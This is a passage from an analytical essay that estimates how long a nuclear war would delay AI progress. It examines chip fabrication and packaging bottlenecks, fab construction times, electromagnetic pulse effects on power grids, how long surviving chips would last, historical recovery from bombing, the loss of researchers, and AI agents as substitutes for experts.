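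Once TSMC has finished every fab it has announced, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below should be in Arizona. But IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026) cites a Taiwanese economist who expects less than 15% of the company's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029. TSMC's first fab in Japan makes older kinds of chips, though Semafor reports that a new plant there will make more advanced ones than the company had planned.

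Industry estimates for 2025 give TSMC about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, Samsung about 7% and China's SMIC about 5%. Samsung makes 2- and 3-nanometre chips in South Korea and has been preparing a fab in Texas. Intel began volume production on its newest process in Arizona in late 2025, mostly for its own processors. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on a 7-nanometre-class process. Export controls stop ASML from selling EUV machines to SMIC, so SMIC prints fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which lowers yields and raises costs. China is therefore less exposed than the United States to the loss of Taiwan, although its chips are worse.

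Yet the supply of advanced wafers may not be the main problem for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers made in 2025, or roughly 400,000. Phones and computers took most of the rest. TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab to make 240,000 wafers a year, and companies other than TSMC make about 330,000 more. If governments gave AI priority for all of these wafers, the fabs outside Taiwan could in principle supply more than AI used in 2025.

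Switching to Samsung or Intel would be slow, because a chip design fits one company's process and moving it can take a year or more of redesign. The newest AI chips also need 3-nanometre fabs, and demand has grown a lot since 2025. But the Arizona fab uses the same family of processes as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, so making slightly older AI chips would not require a new fab.

Lithography is also less of an obstacle if only AI chip production has to be restored. ASML had sold roughly 330 EUV machines by the end of 2025. If TSMC has half of them, ASML would need more than two years to replace them all. But AI's 12% share corresponds to only about 20 machines, which ASML could build in four months at its 2026 rate if it were still operating and other customers waited.

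High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory in AI chips, would be harder to replace than logic wafers. Two of its three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, produce it largely in South Korea, and the third, Micron, makes much of its share in Taiwan and Japan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027. AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they could not get more HBM this way because they already buy nearly all of it.

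The last step is packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips, almost entirely in Taiwan. It only started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Until such plants open, many of the AI processors made in Arizona have to cross the Pacific to be packaged.

Packaging capacity can grow quickly in good conditions. TSMC went from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. It had experienced staff and nearby suppliers, and a company starting elsewhere without them would take longer.

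Server assembly is the easiest part of the supply chain to replace. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble most AI servers, but they have factories in Mexico, the United States and South-East Asia, and the work resembles other electronics assembly. A data centre usually takes a year or two to build, but in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months.

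### How long a fab takes to build

Published estimates for building a fab range from about one year to five, largely because they use different start and end points. McKinsey Global Institute estimates 12 to 16 months from the start of construction to first production in Taiwan and mainland China, and typically 24 months in the United States and Europe. These figures are for a fab that makes 28-nanometre chips, which are much simpler than AI chips. TrendForce cites a study of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The fabs took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production, with averages of 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States.

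Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds fabs, told an industry conference that one very large fab in Taiwan had taken about 20 months, including permits and design, compared with 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe (reported in Semiconductor Digest). Even the usual three to five years for an advanced fab assumes that labour, materials and tools are available (IntelliNews, *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*, 2025).

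TSMC's record in Arizona supports the longer figures. The first fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. The second fab's building was complete in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would only start moving in during the last quarter of 2026. A new 3-nanometre fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan should be much quicker. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October 2026 that TSMC planned to start production there in the first half of 2028.

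Blaschitz attributed Taiwan's speed to experience. Crews there do the same work every day, so their construction drawings can leave out half the detail that a Western builder needs. A war that destroyed Taiwan's industry would also remove some of the world's fastest fab builders, so the 38-month figure is a better guide than the 20-month one to how quickly anyone could replace that industry.

### Power stations and transformers

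TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. That is an average of nearly three gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors.

The slowest part of the grid to replace is the large power transformer, which changes the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and users. Each can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build it to order for a particular site. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid, and estimated that imports met about 80% of American demand. Power stations take longer. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most large gas turbines, and some buyers in 2025 faced waits of up to seven years.

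These waits come from a boom in demand for equipment. After a war, a government could take transformers intended for other customers, and destroyed cities would no longer need power. A data centre near a surviving power station might then have more electricity than it could use, if engineers could connect the two and keep the station supplied with fuel.

Ukraine offers the best recent evidence of how a power grid holds up under attack. By mid-2024 it had lost well over half of its pre-war generating capacity to Russian strikes and occupation, yet repair crews kept most of the country supplied, with long scheduled blackouts. They could do this because European countries sent transformers and exported electricity. The United States and China would need similar help after a nuclear war, but it would be harder to find, because both are among the world's largest makers of electrical equipment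 and each would have attacked the other.

| Step | Who makes it now | Normal time to build or replace |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML alone | A year or more per machine; no precedent for a new maker |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC, about 90% | 20 months for a fab in Taiwan, 3 years or more in the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies, mostly in South Korea | 2 to 4 years for a new plant |
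| Advanced packaging | TSMC, nearly all in Taiwan | 1 to 2 years |
| Servers | Mostly Taiwanese companies, with plants in several countries | Months to a year |
| Data centres | Many builders | 1 to 2 years |
| Large transformers | Many makers, but the United States imports most of its supply | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas power stations | Three main turbine makers | Up to 7 years, including the wait for a turbine |

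### What an electromagnetic pulse would do

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere harms nobody on the ground with blast or heat, but its electromagnetic pulse can reach equipment across a continent. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and these electrons emit a pulse, known as E1, as they curve in the Earth's magnetic field. E1 lasts less than a millionth of a second and can reach tens of thousands of volts per metre. It can damage electronics, especially when they are attached to cables that act as antennas.

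A much slower pulse, E3, follows for up to several minutes, as the explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. It drives current through long power lines, and the longer the line, the higher the voltage. A field of 35 volts per kilometre puts 3,500 volts across a 100-kilometre line. The current is close to direct current, which transformers cannot handle well, so they overheat and upset the voltage of the whole grid. (E2, which comes between the two, resembles lightning, and most equipment already has some protection against it.)

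E1 reaches every point on the ground with a direct line to the explosion. For a burst at height h, the radius of that area is

r = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. At 400 kilometres up, r is about 2,200 kilometres, so one weapon above Kansas would cover most of the continental United States. The pulse is much weaker in some parts of the area than in others.

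The evidence from real explosions is more than 60 years old. In July 1962 the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton weapon, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, the explosion put out about 300 street lights, set off burglar alarms and cut a microwave telephone link, but the islands kept their power. That October the Soviet Union tested a 300-kiloton weapon above Kazakhstan. Russian scientists later described blown fuses along 570 kilometres of telephone line and a fire at a power station.

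Neither test shows what would happen today, because Hawaii's power lines were short and 1962 electronics could withstand far larger surges than modern chips can.

A commission set up by Congress to study the threat from electromagnetic pulses published its main reports in 2004 and 2008. It exposed industrial control systems to simulated pulses, and all of them failed in some way. The commission feared that widespread damage to control systems, combined with the loss of transformers that had few spares, could leave much of the United States without power for months or years. In 2017 its former chairman, William Graham, and its chief of staff told Congress that a year-long blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans.

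The power industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reached a milder conclusion in 2019 after three years of modelling and laboratory tests. It found that a single burst could black out a region of several states but probably not the whole country. E3 would permanently damage only a few transformers, because most would not have time to overheat. E1 might damage or disrupt the digital relays at about 5% of the line terminals in the exposed area, or perhaps 15% with a stronger pulse. If the grid had some protection against E1, EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts.

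The commission and EPRI disagree partly about the strength of the pulse. The commission recommended planning for an E3 field of 85 volts per kilometre, more than twice what EPRI assumed. EPRI's member companies would have to pay for any protection, which gives the industry a reason to prefer the lower figure. But EPRI's case on transformers is stronger, because it modelled how hot they would get instead of inferring their loss from the failure of other equipment. The 90% figure is not based on any published model.

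But EPRI studied one burst over a country otherwise at peace. In a general exchange there might be several bursts, and warheads might also destroy substations and kill repair crews. EPRI's results are most relevant to a theatre exchange or a lone high-altitude burst, where a regional blackout of days or weeks seems more likely than one lasting a year.

Even a short blackout can stop a fab for weeks. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut hit memory-chip fabs in Yokkaichi, Japan, and full production did not return until mid-July. After a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the plant took more than a month to return to near-normal output. The staff had to clean and recalibrate tools and throw away half-finished wafers, even though neither the buildings nor most of the machines had suffered serious damage.

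No public study has tested a modern AI data centre against a strong electromagnetic pulse. Steel racks and buildings give some shielding, but power and network cables would carry the surge indoors. Unplugged spare chips stored in metal cabinets would probably survive.

### Which step would set the minimum time

Restoring the supply of AI chips would take longer than its slowest step, because many steps can't start until others finish. Will Hunt of Georgetown University described the sequence for a single fab in The Brew's *The US wants to get better at manufacturing chips*. Constructing the building takes a year or more, installing and checking the equipment can take another year, and reaching volume production takes at least three more months. After that, about 16 weeks pass between making a processor and shipping the finished AI chip.

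Chipmakers buy their equipment from other companies. A large fab holds about 2,000 tools, and three of the largest toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, have their headquarters around San Francisco Bay. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. San Diego is one of the largest American cities and has a major naval base, so a Chinese attack on American cities or naval bases would very likely include it. ASML could then not finish new EUV machines until it had rebuilt light-source production elsewhere.

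The loss of the toolmakers would gradually affect existing fabs too, because their machines need constant maintenance. Service and upgrades brought in a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2025. Fabs in South Korea or Europe could run on their stocks of parts for a while, then take parts from their weakest machines, but their output would fall throughout.

Suppose that toolmakers need two years to rebuild their own plants, 15 months to build and deliver the first tools, and a year to install and check them in a fab whose building is already finished. Ramping up production then takes three months, and making the first chips takes another four. In sequence, these steps take nearly five years. More money might shorten some of them, but the tools cannot be installed until they have been built.

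The next table applies the same reasoning to each kind of war. The times are rough sums of peacetime figures, so they assume that workers, money and materials are available.

| War | Step that sets the minimum | Time until AI chips are again available in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre exchange, South Korea unharmed | Packaging | About 2 years |
| Theatre exchange that also destroys South Korea's memory plants | High-bandwidth memory | 3 to 4 years |
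| Limited homeland exchange, remote bases only | Packaging, or transformers where the grid is damaged | 2 to 3 years |
| Limited homeland exchange, several large cities | Chipmaking tools | About 5 years |
| General exchange | Chipmaking tools, and the power and ordinary industry needed to make them | At least 5 years, with no reliable upper limit |

In the first case, a useful flow of AI chips would return in two years, but replacing all of Taiwan's output would still take the two to five years that Martin and colleagues estimated. In the last case, recovery in five years is possible only if Europe and Japan escape attack and take over the work of American toolmakers. If they first had to restore their own power and steel supply, recovery would take that much longer.

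### How long the surviving chips would last

Until new chips arrived, research would depend on old ones. The most useful public data on their failures come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In a paper on the model, published in 2024, it listed 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory over 54 days. If each of these had cost it a chip for good, the yearly loss would have been

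(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

At that rate, 62% of the chips would still work after five years and 39% after ten. Meta probably lost fewer chips than the rate implies, because a restart or repair fixes some faults. But losses after a war could be higher, because failures tend to increase with age and operators might lack the spare parts and full maintenance staff that Meta had.

Older chips have held up well so far. Google said in late 2025 that some of its own AI chips were still running at full capacity after seven or eight years. Companies usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, and that reason would disappear if nobody was making newer ones.

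Operators could stretch their supply of chips by running them more slowly and at lower temperatures, keeping some switched off as spares, or stripping broken servers for parts. Pumps, fans, power supplies and network switches might fail before the chips do, but many more factories around the world can make them.

Data centres could afford to pay several times the usual price for electricity, if it was available. Epoch AI cites an estimate that powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at normal American prices, while renting one out brings in more than $15,000. Rationing is a greater danger than cost, as are fuel shortages at data centres that rely on their own generators, since most have enough diesel for only a day or two.

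How much research the old chips could support depends on how fast software improves. Egan cites evidence that the compute needed to match a given AI model halves every eight months. If software keeps improving at this rate, a tenth of the chips survive, and 9% of those fail each year, effective compute would grow about 2.6-fold a year. Laboratories could then train a model as good as the best pre-war ones after two and a half years without new chips. This would take about five and a half years if software improved half as fast, and would be impossible with the old chips alone if software stopped improving.

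After a theatre exchange, nearly all the chips would survive, so researchers could keep working through an outage of several years and would probably make progress. Chips wearing out would hardly affect a distant milestone. Even if 38% of them failed during a five-year outage, by the earlier formula this would add less than a week to the delay for a milestone that had been three years away. The failures would have a larger effect on research during the outage, since fewer chips would mean fewer experiments each year.

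### Whether bombed places recover

Economists have studied how places recover from heavy bombing, and their results are surprisingly hopeful. Donald Davis and David Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), looked at 114 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. American bombers had attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half of the buildings in them. Davis and Weinstein asked whether the cities that shrank most during the war grew fastest after it:

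growth after the war = a + b × (growth during the war)

If b is 0, the losses were permanent, and if it is −1, the cities recovered fully. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of wartime growth they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings. They estimated that b was close to −1. The typical city regained its place among Japanese cities within about 15 years, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth paths, though Hiroshima took longer. In a later paper (2008), they found that cities also tended to recover their particular prewar industries.

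Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found much the same in *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2011). They compared 584 Vietnamese districts using American military records of the bombs that fell on each. Because the Americans might have bombed places that were already poor, Miguel and Roland also estimated the effect using each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the old border between North and South Vietnam, near which the bombing was heaviest. About 25 years after the war, heavily bombed districts were no poorer than others, and had similar population densities, literacy and access to electricity.

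Both studies compare places within one country, so they would not show whether the bombing made all of Japan or Vietnam poorer. They show that a destroyed city can catch up with its neighbours, but not that a country can catch up with where it would have been without the war. Delay in AI research has to be measured against where the research would have been without the war.

The recoveries also had outside help. Japan received American aid and then large American orders during the Korean War, while Vietnam had Soviet support, and its government put extra investment into heavily bombed regions. A study by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) found that bombed cities in West Germany largely recovered their relative size, but those in East Germany did not. The attacks had been similar, which suggests that conditions after the war affected recovery, but the study cannot separate the effect of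 the different economic systems from that of the help each side received.

Germany's wartime ball-bearing industry is a closer parallel to chips than a cotton mill in Osaka, which could buy looms from many manufacturers. About half of the German industry was in one town, Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked the town in August and October 1943 and severely reduced its output. Germany used up stocks, bought bearings from Sweden, moved production elsewhere and redesigned machines to need fewer bearings. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

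Schweinfurt shows that a concentrated industry can sometimes be replaced. Some of the same remedies would work for AI, such as using older chips, simpler packaging and more efficient software. But Sweden could already make ball bearings in 1943, whereas only one country can make EUV machines. The survey also found that bombing had damaged only a small percentage of Germany's machine tools, and workers could often dig them out of a ruined factory and use them again. An EUV machine positions wafers to within a few nanometres, so a collapsed roof would almost certainly destroy it.

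The Japanese evidence gives good reason to think that places like Hsinchu or San Francisco could regain their industries if they had outside help and enough of their people survived, though probably not within the few years that optimists about AI have in mind. A city that recovers in 15 years is a success by the standards of economic history, but 15 years is also the longest estimate for a chip outage.

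## How much would be lost with the people killed

Hiroshima regained its population largely because people moved there. A city that lost its AI researchers or chip engineers would have to attract people with much rarer skills, and a nuclear attack could kill many of those people in a day. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that losing the thousands of AI experts in the San Francisco Bay Area and London would plausibly set AI progress back by years. Their estimate counted experts lost to the draft or evacuation, and they added that if an enemy deliberately killed researchers, some survivors might be afraid to continue. They gave no calculation, and their estimate dates from 2023, when AI models did little of the research.

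### Where the experts live

Beijing is probably now the most important city for AI research. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examines the institutions of every author with a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, and concludes that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the leading research. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, the paper's data put Tsinghua University first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. All three universities are in Beijing. Conference papers understate the importance of the Bay Area, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their most valuable work.

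Sources disagree on which country has more AI experts. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* ranks the United States first in AI talent. The two probably count different people, since an engineer who builds AI systems for an American company may never publish a paper. The trend favours China on either count. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so the country might struggle to replace its dead with immigrants.

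The United States could also lose researchers who survived. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities. Most such researchers stay for a long time. Of 100 Chinese researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American organisations at the time, 87 were still in the United States in 2025 and ten had returned to China. These figures come from a dataset updated by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, as reported by KrASIA.

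A war with China might stop Chinese-born scientists from working in the United States. In 1950 the US government took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, and kept him under partial house arrest for five years. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

Chip engineers and AI researchers mostly live in different places. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, most of them in a few Taiwanese cities. Samsung and SK Hynix do much of their memory work south and south-east of Seoul, and ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. A regional nuclear exchange might therefore kill thousands of chip engineers and hardly any leading AI researchers. The Bay Area is the main exception, because Nvidia and the largest American chip-equipment makers are based there alongside the AI laboratories.

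### Universities that lost scientists or buildings

The best evidence on what happens when a country loses experts comes from Nazi Germany. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish and politically suspect academics, who made up about 15% of university researchers. Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) uses both events to compare science departments at German and Austrian universities. Neither loss was concentrated in departments whose research was already declining, so the study could attribute later differences between departments to the losses.

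When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. This seems to be partly because leading scientists attract other good ones, so a department that lost its best people also made weaker appointments afterwards.

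This evidence supports the pessimists, but it is about departments. The world as a whole lost much less than Germany did, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and kept working. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), found that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who had fled to the United States, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Researchers who escape a nuclear war could similarly increase invention in Europe or Singapore. But Waldinger's case understates the loss from a war in one respect, because researchers who are killed cannot resume their work elsewhere.

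His finding about buildings also applies less well to chips. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that a university can easily buy ordinary laboratories and basic equipment, but research also needs equipment that no market supplies. A chemistry department in 1950 could order new glassware from many firms, whereas a fab that has lost its EUV machines has to wait for ASML, the only supplier, to build new ones. Chipmaking may therefore differ from German universities, where people were harder to replace than buildings, because its people and its facilities may both be very hard to replace.

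*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) found that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. The war had damaged 22% of the top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. The loss of people seemed to reduce output more than the damage to buildings did. The 10% figure may understate the war's effect, because it covers only the early part of the war and papers often appear a year or more after the research is done.

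### Fields that lost a leading scientist

A field may recover even if a department does not. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked, identified by software that groups papers by content, with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. It excluded the dead scientists' own papers to measure only how other people responded.

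After a famous scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Within five years these outsiders had made up for the whole decline. They mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier work, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist who was still alive.

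Companies may recover less easily. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, 2018) studied inventors whose co-inventor died early. Eight years later, the survivors' patent count, weighted by citations, was still about 15% lower than that of comparable inventors. An AI laboratory may be more like these teams than like a subfield of biology, because outsiders cannot read its code or take over its unpublished projects.

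These results are compatible, because a field can recover if good people anywhere take up its problems, whereas a department has to hire them. The subfields are probably the better guide for a worldwide milestone, while American or Chinese AI research could fare more like the German departments. But each subfield in the 2019 study lost only one leading figure, at a median age of 61, and had many living scientists nearby who could step in. An attack on Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco would also kill potential newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields that organise their work differently from the life sciences.

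### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Some of what experts know is missing from their papers. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory succeeded from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and even that contact was not always enough.

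The United States made Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, in the 1980s and later dismantled the plant, apart from a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, decided that it needed to make more. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a GAO audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

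Engineers reconstructed the process from old records and built a new plant, but in March 2007 they found problems with the final batches. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* gives the explanation that Los Alamos National Laboratory later published. The new process made purer Fogbank than the original process had, but the warhead needed the impurity. The records had evidently not made this clear. The agency got the process right in 2008, eight years after deciding to restart production.

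Lost knowledge accounts for only part of the eight years. The agency also had to build the plant, which started up about a year late, and for a time it moved money from the pilot facility to other work. The first refurbished warhead was a year behind schedule, at an extra cost of $69 million, and GAO thought better management might have avoided the delay. Still, the agency had money, peace and several years to prepare, and it was remaking only one material. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin the chip.

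Several companies make advanced chips, which was not true of Fogbank. Engineers at Samsung and Intel know how to run advanced fabs, though their methods differ from TSMC's. Passing on this know-how takes a lot of training even when experienced engineers are alive to teach it. For its Arizona plant, TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan, many for a year or more, and brought experienced Taiwanese staff to Arizona. The plant's good yields suggest that the transfer worked. If an attack killed most of TSMC's experienced engineers in Taiwan, those already in Arizona could keep that plant's process running, but they would have a much harder time developing the next process.

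### How many years of progress the dead would take with them

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ describes how much progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, half as many researchers make progress half as fast. If λ is less than 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so losing half of them slows progress by less than half.

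In this equation, reaching a given level of knowledge takes a fixed total of research effort, with each year's effort counted as L^λ. That is true for any value of φ. Suppose that the number of researchers would have stayed constant in peacetime, and that a share s of them is missing for T years. The loss is then

years of progress lost = T × (1 − (1 − s)^λ)

If half the researchers are missing for ten years, the field loses five years of progress if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, it progresses at 71% of its normal rate and loses about three years. A milestone that was three years away would be reached before the ten years were over, so its delay would be shorter, at three years if λ is 1 and about 15 months if λ is 0.5. Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ for AI research.

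Under the formula, the claim about the Bay Area and London looks a little strong. If those two regions had a tenth of the world's AI researchers, losing those researchers for ten years would delay progress by one year at most, and by about six months if λ is 0.5. A delay of several years would require the regions to have a much larger share of researchers, or researchers who are far more productive than average. The second assumption is reasonable for the few laboratories that train the best models, but it is hard to quantify.

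The formula also covers researchers lost for reasons other than death. If the United States excluded the 38% of its top researchers who graduated from Chinese universities, American research would lose two to four years of progress per decade, assuming these graduates are as productive as their colleagues.

The largest omission is the training of successors. In the sum, the missing half stay missing for ten years, and then fully trained replacements all arrive at once. If replacements arrived steadily over the decade, the loss would fall to 2.5 years with λ at 1, or 1.4 years with λ at 0.5. But a doctorate usually takes four to six years, and many potential supervisors would be dead. If nobody replaced the lost researchers, as seems to have happened in Waldinger's departments, the field would lose another three to five years of progress every decade.

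The formula also treats all researchers as equal and ignores the damage to teams that lose some of their members. Adding the delay from lost people to the delay from lost chips may count some losses twice. During a five-year chip outage, many researchers would have too little compute for their experiments, so losing them would matter less than in peacetime.

### AI models as replacements for researchers

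By late 2026, a laboratory that loses researchers still has its AI agents, if it has chips and power. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday gives a rough estimate of how much they could help. If an agent's workday were as useful as a person's, each unit of human work before the war would come with 3.1 units of agent work, for a total of 4.1. Losing half the researchers would reduce that total to 3.6, a fall of 12%. The table shows the progress lost over ten years in this case and two others.

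| What the war removes | What agents can do | Years lost, λ = 1 | Years lost, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researchers | Nothing that would replace a researcher | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Half the researchers | Any research task | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Half the researchers and 90% of the agents, for lack of chips or power | Any research task | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The second case is too optimistic. People had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, and after the war there would be fewer people to do so. METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests that agents contribute less than their hours imply. If the agents speed up research by a factor of 1.4, which is one of METR's lower estimates, they add the equivalent of 0.4 units of human work when λ is 1. Losing half the researchers would then remove about 3.6 years of progress per decade, which is closer to the first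 case than the second.

AI agents would probably replace some experts better than others. They already write most of the code at Anthropic, so a surviving team could keep running experiments with far fewer programmers. It would be harder to rely on agents to come up with new methods, as Owen and Bye's test of original research suggested. The hardest researchers to replace would be those who decide which experiments are worth running, and many of them live in the cities most at risk.

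In the third case, the loss is larger than if agents did no research. As agents take over more of the work, AI research depends less on its researchers and more on chips and electricity. If a war in 2020 had killed half the researchers and destroyed most of the chips, the surviving researchers could still have done much of their work by hand. In the third case, some survivors could go back to working by hand, but they would be out of practice and slower than before.

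Preserving knowledge takes much less hardware than repeating a leading laboratory's experiments, which would still require a data centre. Copies of open-weight models would survive any plausible war, and many of the largest run on a single server with eight AI chips. Such a server draws about ten kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply. Survivors with one server could ask a model how to train a neural network or repair a cooling system and often get a good answer.

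An AI model might also help train the dead researchers' successors faster. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues gave Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and one in a well-taught class. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Two physics lessons are very different from a doctorate, but the result is some reason to think a country short of teachers could train new researchers faster than in the past.

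Models learn mainly from what people have recorded, so they are weakest on tacit knowledge. A model that had read every surviving document about Fogbank might have recommended the same process that failed. AI research may now be less exposed to this problem, because AI agents leave detailed logs of what they tried and what went wrong. A successor could learn a lot from those logs if copies survived outside the company's data centres and someone had permission to open them.

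### AI models as replacements for chip engineers

Much less evidence exists on whether AI could replace the engineers who run a fab. The most relevant experiment comes from the toolmaker Lam Research. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Keren Kanarik and colleagues simulated one manufacturing step, in which a plasma etches a deep, narrow hole into a chip. Engineers and optimisation algorithms competed to find settings that met the target at the lowest cost. Each trial cost simulated money, because test wafers cost money in a real plant.

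The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms started with no knowledge of the process, and fewer than 5% of their attempts beat the engineer. They did much better when the engineer did the early work and then gave them a narrow range of settings to search, which cut the cost by about half. Engineers were better than the algorithms at finding the right range but worse at the final adjustments.

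Those algorithms are much weaker than the models of 2026, which can apply a good deal of chemistry and physics and would make more sensible first guesses. A modern model could probably do some of the early work that needed an expert in 2023. But Kanarik and colleagues tested only one step, in a simulation that returned results immediately. A real fab has to make and measure the wafers, and a full production run would still take months even if a model suggested better experiments.

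An AI model would also lack TSMC's private data. Companies keep their process settings and records of past failures secret, so the public text used to train models includes very little of this information. If the records survived at a plant in Arizona or Japan, engineers could give them to a model, which might find patterns that a new team would miss. If they were lost with the fabs in Taiwan, the model would have little more information about TSMC's methods than a well-read outsider does.

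Technicians do some of the work by hand, such as opening the machines, replacing worn parts and cleaning the chambers. An experienced technician may notice a fault that the sensors miss. Less experienced people can follow an AI model's instructions to make a repair, which would help where a few skilled technicians had survived to check the results.

AI is therefore likely to shorten the delay from lost AI researchers more than the delay from lost chip engineers. This would limit how much AI helps after a theatre exchange, in which most of the experts killed would be chip engineers. It would also matter in a longer outage, because the AI agents that replace researchers run on chips that eventually wear out, and people would need to know how to make new ones.

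## Whether food, climate and society would hold

The estimates so far assume that survivors have enough to eat and that some governments can still raise taxes, trade and keep order. In the most pessimistic view, an all-out nuclear exchange would destroy food supplies and governments too, and advanced research would stop for generations. Surviving AI models and evacuated engineers would be of little use where most people spent their days looking for food.

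This view combines three claims: that huge numbers of people would starve, that industry would fail to restart, and that nobody would go on to make chips and AI models better than the best pre-war ones. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, even if most people survived and rebuilt steelworks and power stations, there might still be no new AI chips for fifty years.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

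The argument that a nuclear war would cause mass starvation depends mostly on nuclear winter. The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. It covers the process from the first fires to the effects on society.

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If the fires merge, they can form a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air draws in wind from all sides and nearly everything combustible burns. Otherwise the fire moves with the wind in a line, and its heat is less concentrated. Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki burned about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills blocked some of the heat and there was less to burn.

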